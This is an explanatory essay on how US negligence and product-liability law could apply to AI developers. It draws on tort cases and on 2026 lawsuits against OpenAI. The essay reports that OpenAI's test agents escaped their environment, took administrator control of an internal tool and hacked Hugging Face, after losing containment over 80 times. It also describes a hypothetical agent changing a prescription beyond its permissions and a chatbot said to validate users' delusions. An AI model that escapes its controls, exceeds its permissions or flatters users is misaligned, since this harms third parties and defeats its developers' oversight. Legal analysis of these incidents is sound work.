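In a negligence case, industry standards matter mainly to the question of breach, which is whether the company failed to take reasonable care. The plaintiff's lawyers might show that most developers make an AI agent ask a nurse before it changes a prescription, and that this developer didn't. The developer might produce its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that would not show that it took this precaution. A jury would then decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

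### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges north from Virginia when a gale sank two of them off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs on the route had heard the storm forecast by radio and taken shelter. The cargo's owners argued that a tug without a radio was unseaworthy, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

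In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court ruled against an owner whose tugs lacked working radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that tug owners did not generally supply them, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap, worked well enough and could save a ship. What companies usually do is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. Medicine is the main exception, since many states judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do.

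The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such rules in its Restatements. They are not law themselves, but judges often follow them. Its Restatement (Third) of Torts deals with custom and statutes as follows:

| What the company did | Effect in a negligence case |
|---|---|
| Followed industry custom | Evidence that it was careful, but a jury may still find it negligent |
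| Departed from custom in a way that increased the risk | Evidence that it was negligent, but a jury may still find it careful |
| Broke a statute that aims to prevent this kind of accident to this kind of victim | Negligent, unless it has a recognised excuse |
| Complied with the relevant statute | Evidence that it was careful, but a jury may still find that it should have done more |

A developer whose framework says it tests for biological weapons "where appropriate" can skip the test without violating SB 53. If someone then uses its model to poison people, the victims' families could still argue that a reasonable developer would have run the test. Negligence law can require a minimum of care that SB 53 does not, though courts usually enforce it only after somebody has been hurt.

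A developer that promised the test in its framework and skipped it has broken SB 53, but its victims may not benefit from the third rule in the table. SB 53 is about catastrophes, so a judge might decide that a poisoning with three victims is not the kind of accident the law was meant to prevent. The broken promise would still be useful evidence. Courts often let juries see a company's own policies but usually don't treat them as the legal standard, partly because companies could then reduce their legal risk by promising less.

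### Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the risk

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

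If a precaution reduces the probability of a loss without eliminating it, *P* is the size of the reduction. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5% saves $5 million a year on average (0.005 × $1 billion), so reasonable care requires it even if no competitor has it. If it cut the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save $1 million a year, and the developer could leave it out. The safeguard would break even at a reduction of 0.2 percentage points.

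Nobody can measure such a reduction well for frontier AI. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss would expect one about once a century, so it can't learn from experience whether a safeguard has halved the chance. It can test for small, frequent failures, such as opening the wrong file, but it can't run thousands of trials of a billion-dollar disaster. One expert might tell the jury that the safeguard cuts the yearly chance by 0.5 percentage points, and another that it cuts it by 0.05. The safeguard would save an average of $5 million a year on the first estimate and $500,000 on the second, and only the first saving would justify its cost.

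The size of the loss is also uncertain. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing material, according to Hugging Face in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Agents with similar access might have corrupted models that thousands of businesses use. If the loss in the example were $100 million instead of $1 billion, the safeguard would save only $500,000 a year and would no longer be worth $2 million. The developer's own costs are easier to estimate, but they include delay, and a month's lost sales may cost far more than the engineers' time.

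Juries rarely do this arithmetic. A good lawyer looks for a cheap precaution that would clearly have prevented the accident, such as the radio on the tug, so that the jury doesn't need precise estimates.

### When a promise creates a duty

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from dangers they didn't create, but someone who chooses to protect them must do so with reasonable care. Lawyers call failing to do this negligent undertaking. In 1951 a tug ran aground off Louisiana, allegedly because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard didn't have to run a lighthouse there, but once sailors had come to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it had failed.

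A voluntary commitment on AI could create a duty in the same way. Suppose a developer promises hospitals that it will monitor its agents around the clock and stop any that exceed their permissions. A hospital relies on this promise and doesn't buy its own monitoring. The developer then switches its monitor off to save computing power, and an agent changes a patient's prescription. Even if the patient had never heard of the promise, the hospital relied on it, so she could still argue that the developer had taken on the job of protecting patients and done it carelessly.

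The White House Accord is a weaker basis for such a claim. Its signatories promised controls and auditors in general terms, and few victims could show that anyone had skipped a particular precaution because of those promises. Courts also disagree about whether a promise is enough if the company never starts to carry it out. The Restatement's rules on undertakings cover physical harm, so they would not help a customer who lost only money.

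Organisations that test products or write standards can face similar claims. A man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design, and in 1967 a federal judge in Delaware let his claim go to trial.

The best-known case about a standard setter is *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996). William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in 1984. There was no test for the virus yet, but blood banks could have screened out many infected donors by testing for signs of hepatitis B, which was common among people at high risk of AIDS. The association, which inspected blood banks and wrote standards for them, had not recommended this. A jury found it 30% responsible for Snyder's infection. New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict, reasoning that the association had encouraged blood banks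 and the public to rely on its expertise and knew that patients' lives depended on its recommendations.

A California appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about the same association in 1999, in a case about a child who had also caught HIV from a transfusion. SAFA, the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, could therefore face different rules in different states. If it knew of a cheap test for a dangerous AI ability and left the test out of its standards to suit its members, a New Jersey court might let victims sue it. The risk of such lawsuits could make SAFA more careful, but could also make it reluctant to recommend anything while experts still disagree.

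### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

Hugging Face is the obvious company to sue OpenAI over the July attack, but it has not done so. Instead, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents did and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. He has since said he has no plans to sue.

A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST is suing over its own loss, although Duball calls the case a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) details the complaint, in which LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. That law bans knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. Nobody hacked LASST, so it relies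 on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over a business practice that breaks another law. LASST says it lost dozens of hours of staff time briefing regulators and the public on the attack. In 2023 California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a medical association, as long as the staff time was not spent preparing for the lawsuit.

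LASST's timeline, much of which comes from reports by OpenAI and METR, is the most damaging part of its case:

- By 26 May, agents in a test environment had used a flaw in an internal software tool to reach the internet.
- On 26 June they took administrator control of the tool.
- On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised tool offline, and two days later it restarted the tests.
- On 10 and 11 July about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

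OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that the agents acted by themselves, because California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards. The timeline suggests that OpenAI knew its agents could misuse the tool, but not necessarily that it knew they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says it learned that from Hugging Face days later.

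Hugging Face could use the same facts better in a negligence claim, because it would not have to prove knowledge. It could point to the fairly easy precaution of leaving the tests switched off until OpenAI was sure the agents could not escape again.

LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights that the whole community shares. A hack of one company would not normally count as a public nuisance, so the state stresses that future incidents could endanger almost anything that relies on a computer or the internet. The state also calls the attack "entirely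 foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

LASST relies on a computer crime statute, and the state compares OpenAI's conduct with the company's own policies and public statements. Neither bases its case on a published industry standard.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business arm. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. If a judge counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though misleading statements could add many more violations. An order to abate the nuisance could matter much more. The judge would have to specify what safe testing requires so that OpenAI could follow the order, and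 that would in effect set a binding standard for one company.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a negligence case, this would resemble the tug owner's argument that other tugs had no radios either. Pusateri's point could help OpenAI if nobody knew how to contain such agents at a reasonable cost. But it could also hurt the company, because a problem that every lab has noticed is foreseeable. Legal experts predict in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* that foreseeability will become easier to prove as incidents grow more frequent.

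Neither case appears to have produced a ruling on OpenAI's liability by early December 2026.

### When a chatbot counts as a defective product

A person injured by a product can often sue without proving negligence if they can show that the product was defective. Technology companies have long argued that software is a service or a form of speech, not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had become attached to before he killed himself. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

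Industry custom matters in these cases too. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver who lost control of his pickup truck argued that it should have had electronic stability control as standard. Toyota showed that no other maker had made this standard on pickups, and the jury found for the company. California's highest court upheld the verdict. It allowed evidence of industry custom if it helps a jury weigh a design's risks against its benefits, but not merely to show that other makers did the same. A chatbot maker could therefore use competitors' designs to explain why a stricter safeguard would make its product less useful, but not as a complete defence.

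Many plaintiffs plead negligence and defective design together. One woman, suing OpenAI anonymously, makes both claims about GPT-4o, alleging that it validated whatever delusions users presented to it. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Product liability would not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because the models involved were experimental and OpenAI had not put them on the market.

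The Canadian province of British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. The province may have difficulty showing that OpenAI had a duty to act, since American law doesn't usually require a company to stop a stranger's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. An AI company knows much less about most of its users than a therapist knows about a patient, but it may have a detailed record of what they typed. If OpenAI had promised to refer dangerous users to the police, the province could also try to argue negligent undertaking.

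### Proving what caused the harm

The cargo owners in *The T.J. Hooper* had unusually good evidence of causation, because tugs with radios had sailed the same route in the same storm and reached shelter. The hospital patient has no such comparison. She would have to show that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped this agent on this occasion, and the developer could reply that an agent able to get round its permissions might have got round the safeguard too. The best evidence might come from running the same model on the same task many times, with and without the safeguard, which only the developer can easily do.

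Several companies may also share the blame. Meta attributes one of its incidents to Irregular, an outside testing firm that mistakenly gave a Meta model access to the internet. A victim could sue both, and each could try to blame the other. Assembly Bill 316 still allows a company to argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others were also at fault.

### Losses that negligence law doesn't cover

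Courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury to the plaintiff or damage to their property. In 2015 a gas storage site near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of residents moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. California's highest court rejected their claims in 2019, largely because it saw no fair way to decide where liability for such losses should end.

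A rogue agent could cause huge losses of this kind. If it shut down a payment company for a day, thousands of shops would lose sales, but most could not sue the developer for negligence. The payment company would have a better claim, although courts have not settled whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The company might have a stronger claim under California's computer crime law, which lets the owner of a hacked system recover the cost of checking it for damage. But it would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

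People whose personal data an agent exposes may struggle to show any loss unless someone misuses the data. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's allegation that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the analytics company Mixpanel made a similar objection about loss when customers sued it and OpenAI over a cyber attack by human criminals in November 2025. OpenAI asked the court to send its users' claims to individual arbitration, a private process that its terms of use require. A hospital patient who had never used ChatGPT would not have agreed to those terms, so she could probably still go to court.

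### When the company holds the evidence

A plaintiff usually needs a developer's test results, logs and internal messages to show that the developer was careless. She can demand these and question engineers under oath if a judge lets her case proceed, but she first has to allege enough facts to persuade the judge. LASST could do so largely because OpenAI and METR had published reports on the attack. Courts also often keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement can end a case before the public sees the evidence.

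Even a state with subpoena powers can struggle to get evidence from a company. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents. OpenAI describes its response to the incidents as "extensive and transparent".

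The EU is about to make such evidence easier to get. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the person suffered. The directive covers products sold after that date and compensates only individuals, so a business such as Hugging Face could not use it.
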